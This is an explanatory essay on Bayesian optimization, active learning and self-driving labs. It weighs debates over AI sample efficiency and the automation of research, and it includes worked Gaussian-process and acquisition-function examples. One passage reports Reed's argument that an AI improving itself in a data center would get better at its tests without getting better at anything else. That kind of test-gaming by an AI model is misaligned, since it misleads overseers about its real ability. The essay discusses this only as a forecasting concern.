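# Bayesian optimization and active learning as evidence that machines can learn from few experiments

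## What the methods do and what they are said to show

Bayesian optimization and active learning are related methods by which a computer program chooses its own next experiment. An experiment here is one slow or expensive trial that returns a measurement, such as one chemical synthesis or one training run of a neural network. When each trial takes a day and uses up an expensive reagent, trying every option is impractical, so these methods use a statistical rule to choose which trials to run.

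*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces the method to a 1964 paper by Harold Kushner and to work in the 1970s by Močkus and Žilinskas. Engineers used it for decades to design physical systems. Machine learning researchers took it up in large numbers only after 2012, when Snoek and colleagues showed that it could tune the settings of deep neural networks.

More recently, chemists and materials scientists have coupled the methods to robots, and some of these laboratories have needed only tens of experiments to reach the goals their owners set. Many people think that present AI systems need far too much data to do original research, where data are scarce and expensive. A program that finds a good material in forty trials seems to be a counterexample, but whether it is depends a good deal on what people had to supply before the first trial.

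### Once around the loop

*A user's guide to your first self-driving liquid handling lab* (Maroulis, Waynor and colleagues, 2026) teaches the procedure with a home-built pipetting robot and an enzyme test. This is a convenient example because nothing in it is unusual.

People first state a goal and name the variables that the program may change. In this example, the goal is high activity of the enzyme glucose oxidase, and the variables are the concentrations of four reagents. The researchers also use their knowledge of the chemistry to set a lowest and a highest value for each variable. One reagent serves only to make the reaction visible, so they kept its range high enough that it would never limit the reaction. The variables and their ranges define the search space, the set of all experiments the program may choose from. The number of variables is the dimension of the space, which is four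 here. The program cannot propose a fifth reagent or a different temperature, because both lie outside the space.

The program then needs a few results to start from. Maroulis and colleagues spread sixteen mixtures evenly over the space, sixteen being the most their robot could prepare in one go. (There is no agreed rule for the size of this starting set, and practical limits of this kind often settle it.)

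The program fits a surrogate model to these results. This is a statistical model, quick to compute, that predicts the result of an untried experiment and how uncertain that prediction is. The most common kind is the Gaussian process, which assumes that similar experiments give similar results. Its margin of error is narrow near mixtures the robot has already measured and widens farther away from them. The assumption of similarity is an example of a prior, which is whatever a learner assumes before it sees any results from a campaign (a series of experiments run towards one stated goal). Without some prior, the program could not use sixteen measurements to predict the result for a seventeenth mixture.

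A rule called the acquisition function then scores each untried experiment by its predicted value and its uncertainty. Suppose one mixture will almost certainly turn out slightly better than the best so far, while another has a mediocre predicted value with a very wide margin of uncertainty. Testing the first is called exploitation because it relies on existing results, while testing the second is called exploration. Acquisition functions differ in how they balance the two. The most common, expected improvement, is the average amount by which a trial would beat the current best, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Scoring a mixture takes very little computation, so the program can compare a great many of them before the robot uses any reagent.

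The robot then prepares and measures the mixtures with the best scores, in this case six at a time. The program adds the results to its data and fits the surrogate model again. These steps repeat until the money runs out, the model stops improving or an experiment reaches the target. Maroulis and colleagues stopped after four rounds, having run forty experiments in all.

### A best point or a whole map

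The loop's results depend on the acquisition function. For example, a surveyor who can take only forty altitude readings in an unknown region should concentrate them on promising high ground if the goal is to find the highest summit. To map the region, the surveyor should instead take readings wherever the altitude is most uncertain, including in valleys.

Bayesian optimization seeks the best point in a search space by fitting a probabilistic model to past results and using that model to pick the next experiment. Active learning is a broader term for any method in which the learner chooses which data to collect to learn the most from each data point. Its goal may be a good model of the whole space, not only the best point. The two work in much the same way, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes them as sharing a surrogate model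 and a loop and differing only in their target.

The terms "Bayesian optimization" and "active learning" are used differently across fields. Maroulis and colleagues treat Bayesian optimization as a form of active learning, as most laboratory scientists do. *Active Learning and Bayesian Optimization* (2023) places it in the overlap between active learning and adaptive sampling, a family of schemes in which earlier measurements guide later ones. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review from a statistical perspective, firmly distinguishes the two by purpose, because Bayesian optimization tries to maximize a function, not to predict it everywhere.

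A search for the best point can succeed completely and still leave researchers with one excellent recipe and a poor idea of the rest of the space. In the enzyme example, the surrogate model's predictions got worse after the first round because the new experiments came from the region of high activity, where its predictions were weakest. Its accuracy later recovered, and by the end the researchers could tell which reagents raised the activity and which lowered it. Such a search may yield some understanding, but the acquisition function does not reward it.

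### What a self-driving laboratory adds

A chemist could use these methods without a robot, by carrying out the program's suggested experiments by hand and typing in the results. In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses the experiments and machines carry them out, so the loop can run without a person.

Chemists built simple self-driving laboratories in the 1980s, but interest then lapsed for years (Tobias and Wahab, *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, 2025). A modern example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, described at work after midnight in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). Robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays, and each result informs the next experiment. People still set the direction of research, and if a rack jams, the system alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely.

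Robots make each trial cheaper and faster, whereas Bayesian optimization reduces the number of trials. A laboratory can therefore succeed by running many trials. The same article mentions a project of OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks that ran more than 36,000 reactions, so it is not an example of learning from few experiments.

People and machines divide the work in a fairly stable way. Seifrid, Pollice and colleagues built an autonomous laboratory to develop materials for lasers. In *Autonomous Chemical Experiments* (2022), they say that such a laboratory frees researchers to form hypotheses, design campaigns and interpret data. They consider algorithms better at handling many variables at once, and people better at carrying knowledge from one kind of experiment to another. Tobias and Wahab report a scheme that grades software by who sets the search space and who selects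 the experiments within it. In the middle grades, people set the space and the computer selects the experiments. Only in the highest grade does the computer do both. Tobias and Wahab credit RoboRXN, an IBM system for chemical synthesis, with software of that grade, but in 2025 they knew of no laboratory that combined such software with full automation.

To measure what a method's selection of experiments contributes, researchers compare a campaign that uses the method with one in the same space that uses a reference method, often random choice. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the two usual measures. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number the tested method needs. If random choice takes sixty experiments and the tested method takes fifteen, the factor is four. The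 enhancement factor is the tested method's best result divided by the reference method's best result after the same number of experiments. Both measures start counting at the first experiment of the campaign, so they do not account for what either method owes to earlier knowledge.

### Two meanings of sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given performance. People use the phrase for two quite different counts.

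Adesiji and colleagues, like most people who run self-driving laboratories, count only the experiments in one campaign, while critics of current AI usually count everything the system was trained on. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), an essay by a podcast host who interviews AI researchers, takes the second approach. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Developers train the leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly fifty thousand to a million times as much.

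The same learner can look efficient or inefficient depending on whether its earlier learning is counted. A language model may pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, but only after training on trillions of tokens. A teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, after sixteen years of moving about in the physical world. For this reason *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the term "sample efficiency" has no clear meaning until one specifies the learner's priors. On this view, many of the most startling comparisons compare an experienced human with a network that starts from nothing. The objection is fair but doesn't settle the matter, because Dwarkesh counts the teenager's sixteen years and still finds that self-driving cars needed at least a thousand times as much data.

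The amount of data a machine needs to learn is different from the number of experiments it needs to solve a particular problem. Two bad arguments use a fact about one to draw a conclusion about the other. The first is that because language models need trillions of tokens, no machine can make progress where each trial takes a week's work. The second is that because a program optimized an enzyme test in forty trials, machines learn as efficiently as people.

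Neither count includes the knowledge that the researchers supplied in the enzyme test. They knew which four reagents mattered and roughly how much of each to use, and they defined the program's search space accordingly. The program had no training before the campaign, so its forty measurements are both its campaign data and its lifetime data. Counting only those measurements makes it seem to need far less data than any human chemist.

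### Why it matters which comes first

The dispute matters beyond laboratory science because forecasts about AI depend on it. Several of those forecasts involve the automation of research, particularly AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI research to become automated from end to end, with consequences he calls nearly impossible to forecast.

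If good research requires learning as people do, from a handful of trials in an unfamiliar situation, then automated science has to wait until machines can do that, and by then they would probably match people at most other work too. If research doesn't require it, automated science could arrive before general human-level AI and help bring it about. Dwarkesh describes this second sequence as the AI companies' actual plan, which is to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether it can work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts a similar sequence, in which AI will still generalize less well and need more data than people when it first matches them at AI research, but will make up for this with faster thinking and many parallel copies.

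Besides learning from results, researchers must also judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, a skill scientists call research taste. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are "intelligence-limited" and that running more trials would not have produced them. If he is right, a program could be very good at choosing the next point to test in a given space and still lack what research most needs.

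### Three positions

Some argue that research needs humanlike learning. Frontier experiments are few, expensive and often unlike anything tried before, so a researcher has to draw on understanding gained elsewhere to learn a lot from each one. On this view, systems that need masses of data for every new skill cannot do this, and research cannot be automated until there is a better way of learning.

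Others reply that machines already learn from few experiments. Bayesian optimization and active learning are designed for cases where each trial is expensive, and they work without anything resembling a human mind. On this view, humanlike learning is one of several routes to efficient research, and science can be automated before machines learn as humans do.

The third position is that the programs do learn from few experiments, but only after people have reduced the problem to a few variables with known ranges and a goal that an instrument can measure. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) takes this view in passing when it says that self-driving laboratories "remain dependent on controlled search spaces". Someone who holds this view can accept the results of every published campaign and still deny that the program did the hard part.

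## The case that research needs humanlike learning from few trials

The argument that research needs humanlike learning comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Feedback in research is scarce and costly.
2. Present AI systems need far more data than a person does to gain a new skill. (The data here are everything the system trains on, not only the experiments of one campaign.)
3. Nothing else about these systems, such as their speed or their wide knowledge, makes up for this.
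4. So nobody will automate research until machines can learn from a few trials, as people do.

The Bayesian optimization program that tuned the enzyme test gained no skill that it could use elsewhere, and with a new enzyme it would have to start again with another sixteen mixtures, so it isn't a counterexample to the premise about data. Both sides accept that feedback is scarce, but Bayesian optimization challenges the premise that nothing makes up for slow learning. A language model that learns poorly from experiments could leave the choice of experiments to a statistical program that has a suitable prior and needs little compute, and still reach its target in forty trials.

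The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that research keeps demanding skills nobody could have trained a system in beforehand. Much office work doesn't demand such skills. Dwarkesh Patel, who compared a person's 200 million words with a model's trillions of tokens, accepts that developers can train models very wastefully on common tasks and still profit, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. A model is worth training even if it has to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer, though a person who needed that much reading wouldn't be.

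### Judgment that comes from experiments

The difference is probably research taste. A newcomer has no instinct for which test on an unfamiliar alloy would be the most informative. Researchers develop that instinct by running experiments, or watching colleagues run them, and seeing which were worth running. It only partly transfers to other fields, so an excellent chemist who moves into machine learning is a beginner again for a while. It also goes out of date, especially in fast-moving fields, because the results of experiments that used to be informative are now known.

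On this account, each experiment returns a result and also trains the judgment that picks the next one. A team that learns little from each experiment gets less out of its current budget and chooses later experiments less well. Hiring more people doesn't help much if they all share the same budget of experiments. Running ten experiments at once is faster than running them in sequence, but none can benefit from the others' results. Thinking longer about the design helps, though probably with steeply diminishing returns. All of this is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and there is no agreed unit for measuring a researcher's judgment about which experiment to run.

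The usual way of training AI systems on long tasks is poorly suited to this situation. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, explained why in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, a system may take hundreds of thousands of steps towards a solution and learn nothing until it is graded at the end. That is tolerable for programming exercises, because a computer can grade thousands of attempts quickly. But if each attempt were a month-long study that ended in a single verdict, the system would learn only once a month.

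People can learn from an attempt before it ends. A mathematician who gives up on a line of proof halfway through has already learned something about which lines to avoid. Sutskever attributes this to a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going, and he thinks the human one is remarkably reliable. A teenager driving for the first time, for example, can tell immediately when they are driving badly. Sutskever expects value functions to make machine training more efficient too, but he doesn't think their absence is the main problem.

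### Whether scale could close the gap

Dwarkesh Patel argues that teaching current AI each new skill takes a lot of further work, even after general training on trillions of tokens. According to him, each skill requires at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample solutions, grading schemes and explanations of their reasoning. Data companies advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a common training method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

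This is good evidence that new skills take a lot of data in practice. It is weaker evidence about how much data the models need, because a company with plenty of money and a product to sell may well buy more than the minimum.

Larger models also need less data to reach the same performance, so growth might close the gap by itself. The human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts the largest current models at roughly 5 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). He tests the idea with the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022. It gives a model's error in predicting text, called the loss, as

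L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols on the right are constants. E is error that no model can remove. A/N^α is the penalty for having a small model, and B/D^β is the penalty for having little data. The penalties simply add up, so a bigger model does nothing to reduce the penalty for little data.

If a developer splits a fixed computing budget between parameters and data to minimize loss, then αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the penalty for size is β/α times the penalty for data. If the number of parameters then grows without limit, the penalty for size vanishes, and the penalty for data can rise by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returns to its original value. The developer can therefore reach the same loss after dividing the amount of data by (1 + β/α)^(1/β), which is about 8.5 with the published exponents of 0.34 for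 α and 0.28 for β.

Patel puts the figure at roughly ten, whereas he puts the gap between people and models at thousands to millions. Developers can gain a little more by reusing data, since training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on four times as much new text. Even if the two savings multiplied in full, they would come to less than a factor of forty.

The calculation extends a law about how present models learn to predict text to an infinitely large model, far outside the range in which anyone has tested the law. There is also no reason why a brain should obey it. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, and somebody could still find a method on that curve. But if he is right, making current models bigger won't be enough.

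### Better learners or better prepared ones

Sutskever sees models' need for so much data as part of a more basic weakness, which is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practices for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like the first, but even more so. This matters for research because, by definition, nobody has practiced a frontier experiment.

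He was speaking a year ago, and models have improved enormously since, but Forethought still counted generalization among their weaknesses in September 2026.

The LessWrong essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives the main reply, which is that people start with so much prior knowledge. The essay supports this with a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues took a simple platform game, where players climb ladders and avoid spikes, and removed the clues that people rely on. They replaced recognizable objects with plain blocks, added decoys, and covered the background with textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on. They also made things that worked alike look different, and rotated the game 90 degrees so that gravity pulled sideways.

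Individual changes slowed people down substantially. When the researchers masked all the main visual clues about objects at once, people took over twenty minutes to finish, up from under two. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorizing sequences of moves. A learning program tested on a smaller, related game did about as well without most of these clues, since it had never relied on them. Only the loss of visual similarity slowed it.

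So preparation made people at least ten times faster at learning this game. The full effect may be larger, because even in the hardest version players could still see, find their way around and expect objects to stay where they were. But the experiment doesn't show how fast a machine would learn with the same preparation.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, took up that question in a reply to the essay. He agrees that the usual comparison between teenage drivers and self-driving cars is unfair. In the fairer comparison he proposes, a general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of eighteen years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then thirty hours in a real car. Byrnes says that no existing algorithm could then drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have done it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo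 and Tesla did.

The essay's author replied that car computers are part of the problem. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses. The author gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from some two years of varied driving. But two years is much more than thirty hours, and the author conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. Both sides therefore think something is missing but disagree about how much.

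Evolution is another possible source of the human head start. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that the genome could encode a trained brain, because it holds only about three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas the largest models take up terabytes. He thinks it more likely that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself still happens within a lifetime. Sutskever thinks evolution contributed more to sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and evolution has not had time to prepare them for either, so he infers that people have a better way of learning. This is suggestive, although mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as a sense of space.

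Sensory data is harder to count, and there is no agreed method, partly because so much of what we see stays the same from one moment to the next. Patel estimates that including everything a person sees, hears and feels would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still well short of what the leading models train on. The guess in the LessWrong essay is that the same stream matches or exceeds a leading model's training data. But Patel and Byrnes both point out that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, even though sight makes up more than 99% of sensory data by Byrnes's rough estimate. The volume of that data therefore seems unlikely to be the reason people learn so well.

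### Practice in imagination

Some machines already learn quickly if we count only their contact with the real task. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, builds a model of the game as it plays, uses the model to look ahead, and learns more by going back over its old games. After about two hours of play per game, its median score on a standard set of Atari games was above the human baseline. It still does badly at some games in which rewards are rare and come only after long exploration, where a person's general knowledge helps most.

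Byrnes doesn't accept such results as evidence that machines learn as well as brains. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, played forty million games against itself, and he thinks that number matters even if nearly all of those games could have been played inside the program's own model. People don't get a comparable amount of extra experience from imagined practice, because a person replaying a chess game in their head pays little attention to anything else.

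But he also says such techniques are "helpful and important" for anyone with plenty of computing power and strictly limited data. A laboratory where each synthesis takes a day is in a similar position. Imagined experiments take very little time there compared with real ones, so what matters is how many real ones the system needs. The premise about data is therefore less of an obstacle to research than it seems from the token counts, because a machine could do a vast amount of computing per experiment and still need few experiments.

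This only works if the imagined experiments are accurate. An Atari game has fixed rules, and a system can observe them thousands of times in an hour. The LessWrong essay, which is sympathetic to these methods, says that they have shown their efficiency "in tightly bounded environments". A chemist studying an unfamiliar reaction may not have enough observations to build a good model.

### Whether anything makes up for slow learning

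Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought forecast that AI will match people at AI research while still needing more data, describes how this weakness could get worse. Today's models can work with the transformer, the network design behind most of them, because they were trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code that use it. The original paper alone would have taught them far less. If an AI invents something equally important, there will be no such body of human writing about it. The AI could then be worse than people at using its own invention, even if it matches them at using existing techniques.

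Davidson calls this the paradigm tax. AI could write the missing tutorials and examples, but it would have to write a great many, and he notes that such material is often less effective for training than human writing. He thinks the tax will slow progress without stopping it, because companies can also work on better learning methods. The tax would be roughly the same for each new technique, so every step might take, say, 50% longer than it otherwise would and still take less time than the one before.

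His account is useful because it shows how weak learning could hold back research in particular, since new problems lack the plentiful data that old ones have. But his confidence that companies can compensate for weak learning is a judgment about methods that nobody has yet tried on a technique that humans haven't already written about. He is more cautious about the earlier stage, when companies are still trying to automate AI research. He finds it plausible that a lack of data will cause delays there, since there is abundant data on coding and much less that demonstrates research taste.

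In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that the whole debate puts too much weight on learning efficiency. He says that for most tasks the relevant data don't exist in any form, so even a better learner would have nothing to learn from. Models have read a great deal of advice about the card game Dominion, but Claude still isn't very good at it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself, whereas text about a negotiation only describes it.

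He thinks simulation doesn't solve this because the simulator would need a model of what people will want and how they will react before it could be built. An AI that improved itself inside a data center would get better at its tests, with no way to check whether it was getting better at anything else. He warns that the essay is bombastic and often flippant, and he relies more on examples than on measurements.

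If Reed is right, humanlike learning would not be enough for most work, and AI would also need long practice in the real world. He doesn't claim this about AI research, which he treats as possible to automate. He disputes that automating it would quickly lead to superhuman ability at everything else.

Reed and Davidson disagree about how widely a learning method applies. Forethought points out that the algorithm that mastered chess also mastered Go, and that the transformer, designed for text, works for images and sounds. It argues that an efficient learning algorithm found in a data center should therefore work outside it too, and that the data it needed could be gathered in a few months. Reed doubts that anyone could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without testing it on varied real problems. For laboratory science, the two views have much the same practical consequence, because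 either way a person or machine still has to run the experiments.

### Patel changes his mind

Dwarkesh Patel's June essay left open whether AI can automate AI research before it learns as people do. He returned to the question in November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He expects AI to be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but he now expects it by 2030.

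Mathematics did much to persuade Patel. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems each with a million-dollar prize, yet there is little sign that it can ask deep questions or open up new fields. He concludes that a great deal of progress is possible without those abilities, and he thinks this matters even more for AI research. Mathematicians mostly want to understand, so they value a proof largely for the ideas it brings, whereas AI companies mostly want a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody understands why it works.

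In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He counts how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game among the main differences between them and current AI. But he no longer assumes that nothing can make up for these weaknesses in AI research. He argues that the field has many measures that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, so an AI can try a very large number of ideas and keep the ones that work.

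The person who has done most to publicize the gap in data therefore no longer believes that automating AI research requires closing it. Whether he is right depends on evidence about AI research itself. His reasoning is harder to apply to chemistry or materials science, where the only way to check an idea may be to run another expensive experiment.

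## The case that machines already learn from few experiments

A chemist can't try a million syntheses and keep the ones that work, so each choice of experiment matters much more in a laboratory than in a data center. Those who think machines already learn from few experiments start from this fact and argue that a learner needs less data if it chooses its own, and that the mathematics of choosing well is already known. The basic ideas date from the 1950s, according to *Bayesian Optimisation*, a report by Branke, Hutter and colleagues on a November 2025 seminar of 39 researchers. If a formula can pick good experiments, research may not need humanlike learning.

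Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, make one of the broadest claims for the method. Scientific discovery usually has an objective, they argue, so researchers can treat it as a search for the best point. They present Bayesian optimization as the scientific method in computable form, with the surrogate model as the current state of belief. (People still have to define the variables and the goal first.)

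By their account, a typical materials problem has 5 to 15 variables, and one trial takes days to weeks. With only ten settings per variable, five variables give 100,000 combinations. A campaign of forty trials would test 0.04% of them, so its success would depend on what the program can infer about the untested combinations.

### What a learner gains by choosing

The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that "agents", which act for themselves, will be better even at answering questions than "tools", which answer questions and leave all action to humans. This is because an algorithm that can act can also choose what to learn from. Gwern was responding to people who had hoped to make AI safe by building only tools. He lists gains from letting a system choose which parts of an input to study, which examples to train on, what new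 data to request (as in active learning and optimal experiment design), what settings to use for its own network (hyperparameter optimization), and what experiments to run in the outside world.

His main reason is that some data are far more informative than others. If a model already predicts one kind of case accurately, more examples of it add almost nothing, while a single example from an unexplored region may add a great deal. He also imagines a large collection of random robot-arm movements, which would probably contain no successful grip and so be useless for teaching a robot to grip. But a robot that chooses its own movements can try variations on its best attempt so far. Good recipes may be just as rare among random mixtures of chemicals.

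The gains he cites vary a lot. Concentrating measurements on the quantities that are hardest to estimate can improve on an even split by 50% or more, which is useful but not dramatic. He also concedes that the sample efficiency of a system with many such choices "can be better or worse", because learning to make the choices also uses data. Bayesian optimization largely avoids this problem because its rule for choosing is a fixed formula that the program doesn't have to learn.

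### Finding a threshold

Choosing each experiment after seeing the previous results can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a test at any temperature shows without error whether it is solid or liquid. A researcher who must fix all the tests in advance needs 999, one at each whole degree, to locate the melting point to within one degree. A researcher who can wait for each result tests 500 degrees first, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Ten tests are enough, because halving the range ten times divides it by 1,024.

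In general, if ε is the accuracy required as a fraction of the range, it takes about 1/ε tests when all of them are set in advance, and about log₂(1/ε) when each is chosen using the earlier results. Making the answer a thousand times more accurate multiplies the first number by a thousand but adds only about ten to the second. Choosing tests this way takes fewer of them because it skips any whose result is already implied. For example, if the material is solid at 500 degrees, it will also be solid at 300, so it doesn't need to be tested there.

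The same calculation applies to training a classifier, where the costly step is often getting a person to label each example. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, notes that labeling the image collection ImageNet took 48,940 people more than two years. For classifiers that split examples at a threshold, *Activized Learning* (2011) proves that any method that learns from randomly chosen labels has an active counterpart, which chooses the examples to be labeled and needs at most the base-2 logarithm of the original number of labels, plus two. If the original method needs 1,000 labels, the active one needs at most 12.

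Real tests are sometimes wrong, and a single wrong answer sends this search into the wrong half for good. The survey *Active Learning* (2020) warns that plain halving works badly with even a little noise. The obvious remedy is to repeat each test until the average answer is clearly on one side. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) gives a limit on how many tests such a procedure needs. If answers remain clearly more accurate than chance right up to the threshold, the number of tests grows only as the square of log(1/ε), for a given level of confidence. If their accuracy falls toward chance near the threshold, the number grows as a power of 1/ε, and much of the advantage disappears. Zhu points out that savings as large as those in the noiseless example are mostly limited to simple problems with little noise.

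Even the noiseless search relies on the researcher's prior knowledge that the material melts once and stays melted as the temperature rises. If it could switch back and forth between solid and liquid, the researcher could learn nothing about 300 degrees from a test at 500. In most laboratory problems the result rises and falls as the variables change, so the program needs a looser assumption.

### From two results to a prediction

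A Gaussian process makes its assumption of similarity exact with a kernel, a formula that takes two experiments and returns how strongly their results should vary together. Hvarfner (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization Across the Spectrum of Knowledge*, gives a common choice, the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here x and x′ are the settings of the two experiments, and s² is the variance, which describes how far results typically stray from their average. The length ℓ determines how quickly the similarity fades with distance.

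Suppose x is the share of one ingredient in a mixture, from 0 to 1, and the result measures the mixture's quality. With an average of zero, a variance of 1 and a length of 0.2, results from mixtures 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.88. The correlation falls to 0.32 at a distance of 0.3 and to 0.01 at 0.6. Before any experiments, the prediction for every mixture is 0 ± 1, where the margin is one standard deviation.

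The laboratory now runs two experiments and gets 0.5 at x = 0.2 and −0.3 at x = 0.8. The updated prediction for an untried mixture is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with this mean and variance:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = s² − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

In these formulas, y is the list of results, k(x) lists the kernel values between the new mixture and each tested mixture, and K is the table of kernel values between the tested mixtures. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. The inverse, K⁻¹, corrects for overlap, because two tests of nearly the same mixture provide much the same information.

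The two tested mixtures are so far apart that the correction hardly matters, so the sums can be done by hand without it. At x = 0.3, the kernel values are 0.88 for the first experiment and 0.04 for the second. The predicted mean is about 0.88 × 0.5 − 0.04 × 0.3, or 0.43. The variance is about 1 − 0.88² − 0.04², or 0.22, so the standard deviation is 0.47. At x = 0.5, both kernel values are 0.32, and the same sums give a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.89.

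So x = 0.3 looks fairly good because it is close to the better result, while x = 0.5 looks mediocre, but its actual result is very uncertain.

### Which experiment to run next

Suppose the laboratory has ingredients for only these two mixtures and can test only one. An early rule was to pick the experiment with the highest probability of beating the best result so far, 0.5. That probability is 44% at x = 0.3 and 31% at x = 0.5, so the laboratory would test x = 0.3. But the rule counts a tiny improvement as much as a huge one. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes expected improvement as a more satisfying alternative because it also accounts for the size of the gain.

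When the prediction is a normal distribution, expected improvement has an exact formula, which *Joint Parameter and State-Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses for manufacturing problems. With the terms rearranged, it is

EI(x) = (μ − y*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − y*) / σ

and y* is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The first term rewards a high predicted value and the second rewards uncertainty.

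The formula gives about 0.15 for x = 0.3 and 0.18 for x = 0.5, so this rule picks x = 0.5. That mixture is less likely to beat the record, but its average improvement when it does is 0.57, compared with 0.35 for x = 0.3. If the program could choose any mixture from 0 to 1, it would pick x = 0, where expected improvement is highest, at about 0.23. The prediction there is 0.31 ± 0.80, which is promising and very uncertain.

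Another popular rule, the upper confidence bound, is simpler:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + κ σ(x)

The upper confidence bound adds a multiple, κ, of the standard deviation to the predicted mean. The user sets κ, and a larger value gives more weight to uncertainty. With κ at 0.5, x = 0.3 scores 0.67 and x = 0.5 scores 0.51, so the rule picks x = 0.3. With κ at 2, the scores are 1.37 and 1.84, so it picks x = 0.5. The choice switches when κ is about 0.87. Two standard rules can therefore recommend different experiments from the same data and model.

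Expected improvement is the best possible rule if one experiment remains, there is no noise and the laboratory must settle on a mixture it has tested. It may not be the best when more experiments remain, because it doesn't account for how a result would help with later choices. Frazier explains that planning the whole campaign optimally is usually far too hard to compute. In a few special problems where researchers could compute the optimal plan, rules based only on the next experiment did almost as well, and one of them came within 2% of the optimum.

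The upper confidence bound also has guarantees. Hvarfner reports that in many settings its total shortfall from the best possible result grows more slowly than the number of experiments, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. This is reassuring for long campaigns but much less so for the first forty trials. In 2018, Frazier knew of no guarantee for short campaigns that would explain why the usual rules do so well in practice. It is therefore fair to say that the mathematics of choosing the next experiment is known, but less fair to say so of a whole campaign.

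Other rules score experiments directly by the information they should provide. The knowledge gradient measures how much an experiment should raise the highest predicted value anywhere in the space, so an experiment can score well even if its own result is poor. Entropy search selects experiments that should narrow down where the best point lies. Active learning often uses expected information gain, which is the current uncertainty about some quantity minus the average uncertainty that would remain after the experiment.

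The formula for the variance doesn't include the results y, so the program can calculate how much an experiment would reduce its uncertainty before anyone runs it. If the kernel is fixed and the goal is only an accurate map of the space, the program could choose every experiment in advance without making the map less accurate. It needs the results as they come in if the goal is to find the best point, or if it still has to learn the kernel.

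### Noise and batches

Measurements are rarely exact, and a Gaussian process can account for this by adding the noise variance to each diagonal entry of K. If the noise in the example had a standard deviation of 0.3, the result of 0.5 at x = 0.2 would become an estimate of 0.46 ± 0.29. The program would no longer treat the value for that mixture as known exactly, so testing the mixture again might be useful.

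Noise also makes it unclear what counts as an improvement, because the highest measurement so far may be high only by chance. A common fix is to compare against the highest predicted mean among the tested mixtures instead. According to Frazier, the knowledge gradient doesn't need this fix and can do substantially better when noise is high.

Laboratories also often run several experiments at once, as when the robot prepared six enzyme mixtures at a time. Choosing the six mixtures with the highest scores could be wasteful, because they may be nearly identical. The program can instead score the batch as a whole, by the expected improvement of its best member. This is harder to compute, but researchers have done it for batches of up to 128.

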